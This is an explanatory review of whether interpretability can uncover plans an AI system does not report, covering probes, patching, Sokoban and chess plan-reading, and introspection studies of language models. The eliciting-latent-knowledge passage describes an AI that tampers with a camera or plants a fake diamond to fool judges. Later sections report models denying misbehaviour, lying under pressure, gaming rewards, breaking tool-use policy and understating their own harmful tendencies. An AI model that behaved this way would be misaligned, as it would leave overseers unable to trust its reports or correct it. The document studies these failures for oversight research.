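# Can interpretability reveal actions and plans that a model does not report?

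## The question and what is needed to follow it

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes between its input and its output. Researchers would like to use it to find out what an AI system is about to do, or could have done, when the system doesn't report it. How well this works is an open question, and the terms needed to follow it are easiest to learn from a small, harmless example.

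Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines. They replaced the line breaks in ordinary prose with new ones at a fixed width, from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicts the breaks in the right places with high probability, although the text never states the width. To do this, it has to count the characters in the current line, work out how much room is left, and compare that with the length of the word it would otherwise write next. None of this arithmetic appears in the output, which consists of words and line breaks.

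The model's internal state still contains the character count. Gurnee and colleagues recovered it almost exactly by fitting a linear formula to the model's internal numbers (an R² of 0.985, where 1 is a perfect fit). When they erased the part of the internal state that carries the count, the model got much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly any worse at predicting anything else. When they replaced the count in one sentence with the value for a different column, the model's decision about whether to break the line changed accordingly.

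A hidden character count is harmless, but a system could hold information that people would very much want to know in the same way, such as which of two actions it will take next.

### Activations and the residual stream

A learned agent is a system that picks actions and that got its way of picking from training, where an older kind of program would have followed rules that somebody wrote down. Its policy is the mapping from what it observes to how likely it is to take each available action. For a network that plays a board game, the actions are moves. For a language model, the observation is the text so far and the action is the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. (A language model that edits files or sends email does so by writing tokens that other software carries out, so the same picture covers it.)

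The network computes its choice in stages called layers. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one position in the input. Most current language models are transformers, in which each token position also has a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and that layers use to pass results to one another.

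Their account also explains how the residual stream can hold so much information that never reaches the output. In large models it can have tens of thousands of dimensions, and whatever a layer writes stays there until a later layer deletes it. The last step, which turns the vector into a score for each possible next token, mostly interacts with a small fraction of those dimensions, leaving the rest free for intermediate results. A simpler reason is that the model emits only one token at each position, so nearly everything in a vector of that size must be left out of the output.

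### Encoded, used, reportable

Three claims about the character count are easy to confuse. The first is that the activations encode it, so someone with access to them could recover it. The second is that the model uses it, so a different count would have led to a different choice. The third is that the model can report it, so it answers some question about the count correctly because of what the activations hold.

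The usual evidence that a model encodes a property comes from a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict the property from the model's activations. If the probe does well on examples it was not trained on, the activations contain that information. But the information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by any later computation, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. A probe that does badly may just be too simple to find information that is there.

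A deterministic model computes its activations from the prompt, so they can contain no information that the prompt did not already determine. Sion (2026) points out in *Before the Choice* that a probe used to look for plans may therefore be reconstructing the answer from traces of the prompt, even though the model itself never computed it. A text baseline, which is a second predictor that gets only the prompt or the visible output, can test for this. If it predicts as well as the probe, reading the activations has provided no advantage.

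None of this touches use. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) contains a network small enough to check by hand. It takes three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*, and has three internal units, which hold *i* + *j*, *i* + *j* + *k*, and *k*. The output is

0 · (*i* + *j*) + 1 · (*i* + *j* + *k*) + 0 · *k*.

When the network is given 2, 3 and 4, its units hold 5, 9 and 4, and it outputs 9. Changing the 5 to 500 leaves the output at 9, so the network does not use the first unit to compute the total. A probe on that unit still recovers *i* + *j* without error, which could wrongly suggest that the network adds the first two numbers on the way to the total.

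Real networks show the same gap, in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) used probes and patching to study image networks that count objects. Patching replaces part of an activation with the matching part from another run. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the positions that cover the objects, but patching those positions no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching such positions flipped the answer, although probes found little information about the count there. Probing alone would therefore have pointed to the wrong layer, while patching alone would have found a layer that matters without showing what information it carries.

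To show use, then, one has to intervene. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) gives the standard recipe: remove or change the information selectively, and see whether what comes downstream changes as expected. Patching is one way to do it. Steering, which adds a vector to the activations, is another. The words "as expected" matter here, because almost any sufficiently violent edit to a network will change its behaviour somehow. The line-break result is persuasive because the damage stayed with the line breaks. (A philosophical treatment, *Representation in large language models* (2025), puts a condition in between: information can be present in a form that later layers are able to exploit, or in a form that only an outside probe can get at.)

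Reportability is the hardest of these to establish, because a model can answer correctly without drawing on the state it describes. For example, a model may correctly call itself a transformer-based language model only because it was trained to say so. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this example to distinguish accuracy from grounding, which requires the answer to causally depend on the state it describes. *Don't Ask* (2026) credits a similar requirement to Comsa and Shanahan, and mentions that classifiers that see only the input can match several published introspection results. If an outsider can get the answer from the prompt, the model may have got it there too. Good evidence would be a self-report (what the model says, when asked, about its own states, reasons or future behaviour) that is true and that changes when somebody changes the underlying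 state but not the prompt.

### When the report is missing

People, too, can fail to report what influenced their choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. When interviewers asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. When asked directly whether position could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it.

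The shoppers failed to report the effect of position in two different ways. They first left it unmentioned, although it affected their choice, and then misreported it when asked directly. Neither failure shows that the effect was unreportable, meaning that no way of asking could draw it out. The distinction matters for language models because a model ordinarily leaves almost everything about its own processing unmentioned. For example, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* records that a later Claude model wraps text at about the right column without mentioning a character count, yet answers "46" when asked for the count.

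Nobody can try every possible question, so "unreportable" always means that the questions tried so far have failed to elicit a report. Latané and Darley, whose work Nisbett and Wilson review, found that people are less likely to help a stranger in distress when there are other witnesses, yet insist that the others made no difference. They asked subtly, bluntly and in every other way they could think of, and kept getting the same denial, which is about as strong as evidence for unreportability gets.

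A model's failure to answer one question is weak evidence that it cannot report something. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes further training that taught a model to avoid certain ingredients in dishes. Compliance rose from 4% to 90%, but the model's score for stating its constraints on request fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. The failure was specific to listing the constraints. A different verbal self-report from the model was more accurate than a probe on its activations.

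*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) distinguishes the possibilities more systematically. The model may misread the question, withhold the answer, fail to put what it knows into words, or have no access to the fact, and each of these calls for a different follow-up. For withholding, the study tried forced choices between two options, which recovered some information only where the model had met direct questions with blanket denials.

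Nisbett and Wilson think the shoppers were applying a theory rather than consulting their own reasons. When people are asked why they chose something, they look for a plausible cause, such as the quality of the fabric, and report that. The theory is sometimes right, and then the report is right too, even though no introspection took place. Their best illustration is a 1931 experiment by Maier, in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. Most were stuck until Maier casually set one cord swinging, and then they typically made a pendulum of it within 45 seconds. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third credited the hint. Even their reports may not show real insight, because Maier had shown some people a useless cue beforehand, and all of those people credited the useless cue and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

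*Strangers to Themselves* finds what looks like a similar pattern in language models. A model's descriptions of itself fit other models about as well as they fit that model. This is what we would expect if the descriptions came from a general theory of how language models behave, stated in the first person.

The 1977 evidence has limits, some of which the authors acknowledge. They chose situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them, though their own guesses about which influences would matter proved no better than their subjects' reports. The stockings result also applies only to the group. We can't tell which of the 52 shoppers were swayed by position, because we can't return a shopper to the same moment with the stockings rearranged. Researchers can rerun a neural network from the same starting point with its input rearranged, and can also change a single internal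 quantity while holding the rest fixed. This is the main reason to hope that the question will be easier to answer for machines than it has been for people.

Some agents have no language and so cannot report their plans. Sion describes recordings that Johnson and Redish made in 2007 from the hippocampus, a brain region that tracks location, as rats approached a fork in a maze. The location that the researchers decoded from the cells moved ahead of the animal, at times down one path and then down the other. The rat's final turn would not have revealed this, because a rat could turn left out of habit or after comparing the two routes. A network that has learned only to play a board game also has no language. Researchers can ask what it encodes and what it uses, but the term "reportable" does not apply to it.

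### Eliciting latent knowledge

In AI safety, the question also comes from a thought experiment about a machine that cannot speak. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A learned predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A search procedure then picks the actions whose predicted video looks good to human judges. Some videos look good because the diamond is safe, and others because the actions have put a fake on the pedestal or tampered with the camera. To predict the video correctly when it is misleading, the predictor has to represent the fake or the tampering somewhere in its computation. Its latent knowledge is the facts it relies on that the video leaves out and that would change the judges' verdict.

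The predictor outputs video and can't answer questions. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, which takes the predictor's internal state and answers questions about it in words. They suppose that developers train the reporter on easy cases, where people can be confident of the right answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in hard cases.

But two different reporters would pass that training. The direct translator puts the predictor's representation of events into human terms. The human simulator answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. They give the same answers on the easy cases, but when the tampering is too clever for a person to spot, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there. If the people who label the training data make mistakes, the human simulator will score better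 in training because it reproduces those mistakes.

The human simulator resembles the shopper who praises the fabric. Both base their answers on what would seem plausible to an onlooker, not on the fact that drove the outcome. Christiano, Cotra and Xu don't claim to know which kind of reporter would result from training, but they argue that good answers on cases people can check don't show which kind it is.

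This is why the work has to start from a target whose right answer the researcher knows independently, such as a position on a board, a goal deliberately trained into the model, or the action the agent goes on to take. Otherwise the researcher cannot score the model's answers or the probe's. The next step is to ask the model in several ways, because asking takes little effort and a correct answer makes much of the remaining work unnecessary. The researcher then reads the activations, compares the result with a text baseline, and edits what was read to see whether the action changes accordingly. After these steps, the researcher can judge whether the evidence supports the claim that the information is encoded, that it is used, or that the model can report it. Game-playing networks are the natural place to begin, because the rules of the game supply exact right answers and the asking step does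 not apply.

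## Recovering plans from game-playing networks that cannot speak

In a game, the rules determine which moves are legal, a strong program can identify the good ones, and the game record shows which one the network played. Researchers can check a plan read from the network's activations against all three.

### A board without a plan

A network can hold information that matters for its next move without holding a plan. One example is Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on lists of Othello moves (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022, *Emergent World Representations*). In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board, and each move must capture some of the opponent's discs. The model never received a picture of the board, but the moves it produces are nearly always legal (*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025).

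Li and colleagues found that the model's activations represent the state of the board. A non-linear probe could predict with high accuracy whether each square was black, white or empty, while a linear probe did badly. When they edited the activations to fit a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to match in some situations.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the first linear probe had failed because it used the wrong labels. It labelled discs as black or white, but the model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, so black and white swap roles every turn. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe works, and according to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) it works even on a single-layer version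 of the model.

The decoded board determines which moves are legal now, but not which one the model will pick or what would happen three moves later. Training did little to encourage looking ahead, because the model only had to produce legal moves, and a losing move can be legal. Evidence of a plan has to concern future moves and show that they bear on the present one.

### Reading a route in Sokoban

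Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player moves around a walled grid, pushing boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and the level may be lost. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in an agent that had learned the game from rewards alone. The agent was "model-free", meaning it had no built-in simulator for trying out moves before making them. Agents of this type were already known to solve more levels when given extra time before moving, but learned rules of thumb could conceivably also produce this effect.

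The network has three layers and runs through all of them three times, called "ticks", before each move. Every layer stores 32 numbers for each square of the 8×8 grid, so the network's memory has the same layout as the level.

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would represent its plan as information about individual squares. For each square, they tried to predict two properties, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each property can be up, down, left, right or never. The correct values depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers can determine them only from the record of play after the episode ends.

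The main probe was linear and used only the network's 32 activations for the square in question, so it had just 160 adjustable parameters. It vastly outperformed a baseline probe that used the raw contents of the same square. Widening the input to a 3×3 patch helped the baseline a lot but barely helped the main probe. The comparison shows that the network had worked out a route and stored the result in its activations for the square concerned. It does not show that the future was unpredictable from the board, since a good Sokoban solver could predict much of it, while a probe given one raw square cannot work out a route.

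When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions on the board as arrows, the arrows mostly joined into paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew from tick to tick, several at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Some of the paths changed. In one level, the arrows first traced a short route that turned out to be blocked, then a longer one that worked. In another, the decoded plan switched which box would go to which target before the agent had pushed either box.

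These examples were selected, but Bush and colleagues also tested the agent across 1,000 episodes. They held it still for the first five steps of each episode, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and the decoded arrows matched its later behaviour better as the ticks went by. They also compared snapshots of the network from the first part of its training. The agent began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could decode its plans well.

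To test whether the agent uses the information the probes read, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the agent's activations at the squares of the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. This worked in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer, when the routes were for the agent itself, and in 56% at the first layer and 81% at the third when they were for a box.

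Random vectors of similar size also sent the agent the long way about 30% of the time, though the rate varied greatly between vectors. With only two routes available, disrupting the agent's choice of one is sometimes enough to make it take the other. The box result at the third layer is more convincing, because random vectors succeeded only 4% of the time there.

### The routes the agent drops

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied the same kind of network in more detail and found that they did not need probes. Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 numbers, called channels, for every square. Of these 96 channels, they identified 59 that directly mark where the agent or a box will go, which they call path channels. For example, a high value in a "right" channel at some square means that the agent will push a box on that square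 to the right.

Erasing what the path channels had carried over from the previous step lowered the agent's solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels does not fully explain the gap, because erasing a random 37 of them still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

Reading the channels directly also gave better control than using probes. Changing the box channels made the agent take a chosen alternative action in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for vectors from a probe. For the channels that mark the agent's own path, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the gap to the probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. A probe can therefore predict the agent's route well while relying partly on channels that play no role in choosing it.

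The plan sits in identifiable channels, so researchers could trace how the network's weights build it. Some weights start short path segments next to boxes and targets, and others extend each segment one square at a time, going straight where possible and turning where necessary. Walls produce negative values. When a segment runs into a wall, the negative value travels back along the segment and erases its last few steps, leaving room for an alternative. Where two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

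Taufeeque and colleagues demonstrated the competition in a level with two equally good routes for a box, down then right or right then down. Both routes were active in the path channels at first, but within a couple of steps the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When they set the weights between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

The losing route never shows in the agent's behaviour, and someone who read the activations only at the moment of the push would miss it too. Finding an abandoned plan therefore depends on reading the activations at the right tick as well as in the right place.

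The same analysis turned up something about why one route beats another. The training reward deducts 0.1 for every step, so one might expect the network to store a lower value for a longer path. The path channels contain nothing of the kind. Shorter routes usually win because they connect box and target sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. Even a correct reading of a plan together with the reward would have suggested the wrong explanation of the choice. (Their account is also incomplete: they could not find a meaning for 21 of the 96 channels.)

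### Looking ahead in chess

Sokoban agents are small, and researchers train them largely for study. Leela Chess Zero (Leela), by contrast, is the strongest chess engine built on a neural network. It normally combines its network with a program that searches through lines of play. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network takes in a position and assigns a probability to every legal move in a single pass through 15 layers, so any looking ahead has to happen inside that pass.

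The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so every square has its own residual stream. Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. The question is whether h4 already matters when the network chooses the knight move.

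For every puzzle, the researchers altered the position slightly, for instance by adding or removing a piece, in a way that changed Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They then patched activations from the altered position into the original, one square and one layer at a time. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands cut the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Patching the most sensitive square in each puzzle, other than the altered one and those where the first and third moves land, had an average effect of only 0.55.

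They also found part of the route by which this information reaches the decision. An attention head is a component of a transformer that moves information between positions, and one head in layer 12 often moves it from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting that connection to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

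A probe on Leela predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network. The 92% applies only to puzzles that have a single best line and that Leela solves. Sacrifices are heavily overrepresented in these puzzles, and the results are weaker for puzzles without them. Jenner and colleagues chose the puzzles because look-ahead seemed most likely there, and they do not claim that Leela uses it in every position.

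*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer lines. The fifth move usually had a measurable influence on the first, and a probe could still detect the seventh, though with low accuracy. Cruz also collected 609 puzzles in which the network was about evenly split between two good first moves. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often raised the odds of the first move in the other. This would be expected if the network weighs the two lines against each other, a possibility Jenner and colleagues had not tested.

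Cruz adds that none of this settles whether the network truly plans or matches sophisticated patterns. The difference may not matter much to someone who only wants to predict the next few moves in a familiar position. It matters more in unfamiliar positions, where a learned pattern could fail but a general procedure might still work.

### A solution found and then overruled

Puzzles that Leela gets wrong pose a more serious challenge to reading behaviour from plans. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) adapted the logit lens, which applies a network's final output step to an earlier layer, as if the computation had stopped there. Using selection criteria much like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which an earlier layer ranks the winning move first but the final output does not. Nearly half end in checkmate.

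Luck does not fully explain how the earlier layers find these moves. It was a plausible explanation because the middle layers play weak chess on their own and favour attacking moves, which puzzles tend to reward. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles and got much the same pattern as on the solved ones. Probes could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues then cut the single connection in layer 12 in cases where patching had revealed look-ahead and the winning move was still ranked first just before the last layer. The move lost first place in 29.9% of these cases, so that connection evidently does not account for most of them.

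The network usually plays a safer move instead. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move, one without a check or capture. A separate output of the network estimates the chance of winning from a given position. In 97.0% of cases, this estimate is higher after the correct move than after the move the network plays.

Sandmann and colleagues then steered the network at a late layer so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which supports their view that a learned preference for safe play had overridden the solution. But on a more general set of puzzles, the steered network also solved about a third of those that no layer had solved before, and it failed 129 that it had solved without steering. Some of the effect must therefore come from making the network play less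 cautiously in general, which often helps in puzzles.

The sacrifice could be read from Leela's middle layers, but Leela did not play it, so a prediction based on those layers would have been wrong. The encoded look-ahead did influence the decision, since removing it lowered the probability of the winning move, but not enough to determine the move. Showing that a plan influences behaviour therefore does not show that the agent will carry it out, and a forecast has to account for whatever else feeds into the decision.

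### Concepts that nobody had named

In all of these studies, the researchers knew in advance what they were looking for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead looked in AlphaZero for chess ideas that people do not have yet, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero taught itself chess. It combines a neural network with a search procedure that explores and records possible continuations, so researchers can inspect the plans it rejects without looking inside the network.

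Their method uses that record. From a given position, they take the line of play that AlphaZero judges best and a line that it judges worse. Let *z*ₜ⁺ be the network's activations after *t* moves of the better line, and *z*ₜ⁻ the activations after *t* moves of the worse one. They then look for the vector *v* whose entries have the smallest total absolute size, subject to

*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every *t*.

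The condition requires whatever *v* measures to be at least as strong at each point of the chosen line as at the same point of the rejected one. Keeping the total size of *v*'s entries small pushes most of them to zero, which keeps *v* simple. To find something that AlphaZero avoids, they reverse the inequality. They also add rejected lines that branch off later, which rules out more vectors that would satisfy the conditions by accident.

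Many accidental vectors remain, so the method applies two filters. The first keeps only teachable concepts, meaning that example positions help another AI system that lacks the concept choose better moves. The second keeps only novel concepts, meaning that they contain information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games.

Schut and colleagues then presented the surviving concepts to four of the world's top grandmasters as positions to solve. In one position, most strong players would capture on h5 with a rook and continue the attack on Black's king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board. This plan is slow and relieves the pressure on the king, but it is the only way to keep White's advantage. After studying AlphaZero's moves in such positions, the grandmasters chose the same moves as AlphaZero more often than before.

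The study tested only four players and compared them with their own earlier performance, so it is hard to separate learning a concept from getting used to the exercise, or from variation in how hard the positions were. Agreement with AlphaZero's moves is also an indirect measure of learning, because a player could improve by noticing that AlphaZero often plays slow manoeuvres, without grasping the particular idea. The study suggests that people can learn something from vectors extracted in this way, but it doesn't show how much a typical player would learn, let alone someone outside chess.

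Schut and colleagues say they taught the concepts by example because the concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them. A system that could speak might face the same problem, and its self-reports might leave out some of its reasons because no available words fit them.

### Where the list of actions runs out

The Sokoban and Leela results show that a trained network can represent its future moves in a form that people can read, and that changing this representation can change what the network does. But the researchers relied heavily on the structure of the games. Bush and colleagues, for example, could list five possible values for every square before they looked at any activations. No such list exists for an agent that writes emails or edits files, because it can carry out the same act in countless wordings, and two very different acts may begin with the same word.

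Researchers also had a better idea of where to look in the game-playing networks. Both the Sokoban network and Leela keep information about a square at a matching place in their activations, so Jenner and colleagues could guess that the third move would show up at the square where the piece lands. A plan to send an email later has no matching square, so a researcher who doesn't know which token position or layer holds it has to search many of them, which makes a chance match more likely.

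The hardest problem is interpreting a probe reading that doesn't match the network's action. In Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues could distinguish a real plan that the network didn't follow from a probe error by watching one route suppress another. Sandmann and colleagues could do the same in chess because an engine can confirm that the forgotten move was the winning one. Open-ended tasks often have no best continuation to check against, and testing for actions that a language model considered but did not take requires different methods. However, researchers can ask a language model what it is going to do, which they can't do with these game-playing networks.

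## Asking the model and checking its answers against what it does

A language model will usually answer when asked what it is going to do or why it did something. Researchers can check the answer against the model's behaviour, just as Bush and colleagues checked decoded Sokoban routes against the record of play. What the check can show depends on how they ask.

### When and how to ask

It is most natural to ask a model about an action afterward, but by then its output is part of the text in front of it, and it can draw conclusions from that text as any reader could. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025) gives an example involving temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. The model is not told its temperature. Comsa and Shanahan had Google's Gemini write a sentence and then work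 out whether its temperature was high or low, and its answer was correct.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether a model needs access to its own internal state to give such answers. It compared models that judged the temperature used to generate their own sentence with models that saw only the prompt and the finished sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the models judging their own sentences were no more accurate. The answers followed the style of the writing rather than the actual temperature, so a model that had written a "factual" sentence on request would generally report a low temperature.

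When a model gives a correct answer afterwards, it may have worked that answer out only by reading its own output. This is the main danger for anyone looking for unreported plans, because a reason inferred afterwards played no part in what the model did.

Asking beforehand removes that clue, but if the prediction stays in the context, the model may act to match it. The prediction would then come true even if the model had not settled on an action when it answered. Researchers can avoid this by asking about the situation as a hypothetical in a fresh context and running the model on the real situation separately, so that neither run can copy from the other. But a model may treat a situation described to it differently from one it is actually in.

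Asking a model what it is doing while it acts interrupts it, which may change what it does next. Reading its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer, avoids the interruption, but that text is not guaranteed to mention everything that influences the answer.

The wording of the question also affects what can be learned from the answer. An open question ("Why did you choose this?") lets the model decide what is worth mentioning, so an omission is hard to interpret. A closed question ("Did the hint affect you?") shows whether the model will admit to one particular thing, but it also suggests an answer, and the model can be right by luck. For example, a model that completes number sequences with an even number 80% of the time can score 80% at predicting itself by always saying "even".

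Models also tend to deny bad behaviour when asked about it directly. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would abandon a correct answer under pushback 0% of the time, whatever the subject, which was false. Making models choose the situation in which they would misbehave more avoided some of this denial. Across all the behaviours in the study, the average correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.22 for these forced choices and 0.04 for direct questions, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

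### Comparing the model with an outsider

Anyone can predict that a model will name Paris as the capital of France, so a model that predicts this about itself hasn't shown that it has inside knowledge of its own behavior. Researchers therefore compare the model with an outside predictor, usually another model, that has the same public information. If the model predicts its own behavior better than the outside predictor does, it may be using information that the outside predictor lacks.

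In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) built an influential test of this kind. They put a prompt inside a hypothetical question and asked the model for a property of the response it would give, such as the second character or whether a number in the response would be even. Asking for the whole response would have been too easy, because the model could ignore the hypothetical and respond to the prompt. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

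At first, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as a rule that always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model further on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They also trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour. On types of prompt that neither had seen in this training, Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. In the other direction, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so general ability can't explain the advantage. With more examples, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%, still below Llama's accuracy at predicting itself.

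They then changed the behaviour of the self-trained GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without training it on any questions about itself. Where its behaviour changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the model had only memorised facts about its earlier behaviour, its predictions should have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

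Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves, internally computing the response they would give and then working out the property from it. This would explain why the method fails for long responses, which a model probably can't compute in full while producing a single word. Even after training, models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they predicted the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character, or the length of their response.

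The advantage of self-prediction also disappeared for a behaviour of more practical concern, whether a model would switch its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks on which self-prediction works have no practical use, because one could run the model and observe what it does.

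A model's answers may fit its own behaviour best simply because the same training shaped both. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore argue that the outside predictor should be nearly identical to the model. They tested 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. For pairs of sentences, they measured which one each model gave the higher probability, then asked the model which was better English. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a near-copy.

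Song and colleagues did not train their models in self-prediction, so their result does not refute Binder and colleagues. But Llama and GPT-4o are far from near-copies, so similarity could explain part of the advantage Binder and colleagues measured.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, did find an advantage without such training. On 796 items, with tasks such as predicting a particular word in the coming response, models on average predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (*p* = 0.021). This is a weaker test than either of the previous two, because the other models were neither near-copies of the model they predicted nor trained on the behaviour they had to predict.

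Naphade and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to predict, without reasoning, how it would resolve ethical dilemmas after reasoning. Its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers to the dilemmas were. The researchers conclude that the model has access to its later decisions, but their analysis of another model suggests a simpler possible explanation. Asking that model for a prediction spread its attention more widely over the text, which they think leads to a more careful analysis of the dilemma. More careful analysis would bring a model's answer closer to the reasoned one even if the model had no access to its later decision.

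Models' predictions about themselves are much worse for the kinds of behaviour that safety researchers care about. *Strangers to Themselves* used nine evaluations of behaviours such as lying under pressure, gaming a reward and breaking a company's policy while using its tools. It compared how often each model did these things in various situations with the model's own predictions. The correlation was 0.04, rising to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions. Asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, and other models' answers about *themselves* predicted the target model better still, at 0.35. Frontier models predicted their own behaviour no better than smaller ones did. Asking models about themselves rather than a generic agent had one consistent effect, which was to lower their predicted rates of harmful behaviour by 15 percentage points.

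In the evaluations of policy violations by tool-using agents, up to about 97% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the individual model, so the models did have something distinctive about themselves to predict. But they saw only the start of each interaction, so they may have failed because the outcome was hard to foresee, much as long responses were for the models Binder and colleagues tested.

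Even if a model did predict its own behaviour better than outsiders could, this would not show that it inspects its own states. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that everything a language model does is a computation over its internal states, including judging whether a film review is positive, which nobody calls introspection. They note that a model could produce Binder and colleagues' result by simulating its own behaviour, without a separate faculty for monitoring itself. Simulation would be enough for someone who only wants to know the model's next action, but it would not reveal why the model takes that action.

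### Reporting learned habits and preferences

To test a model's reports about the reasons for its behaviour, researchers need to know the right answer, and one way is to create the reason themselves. According to *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), Betley and colleagues (2025) did this in *Tell me about yourself* by fine-tuning models on examples of a tendency such as risk-seeking. The models could then describe that tendency with significant accuracy, although nothing in the prompt hinted at it. Song and colleagues mention another case, in which models trained to write insecure code could state that their code was insecure.

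Plunkett and colleagues wanted to know whether models could also report something more exact. They invented 100 agents, each of whom faces one kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, is always choosing between two condos. The options differ on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each agent has a weight for every attribute, drawn at random between −100 and +100. The agent picks the option with the higher total

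*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *w*₄*x*₄ + *w*₅*x*₅,

where *w* is the agent's weight for an attribute and *x* is the option's normalised value on it. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 such choices without ever showing them the weights.

They then had the models make new choices for each agent and used these choices to estimate the weights the models were actually using. In separate contexts, they asked the models to report the weights without stating a choice. The reported and actual weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The models could not have inferred the weights from earlier choices, because there were none in the context. They are also unlikely to have guessed the weights from common sense, since the same questions gave correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 before fine-tuning. Still, a correlation of 0.54 means the reports account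 for less than a third of the variation in the weights.

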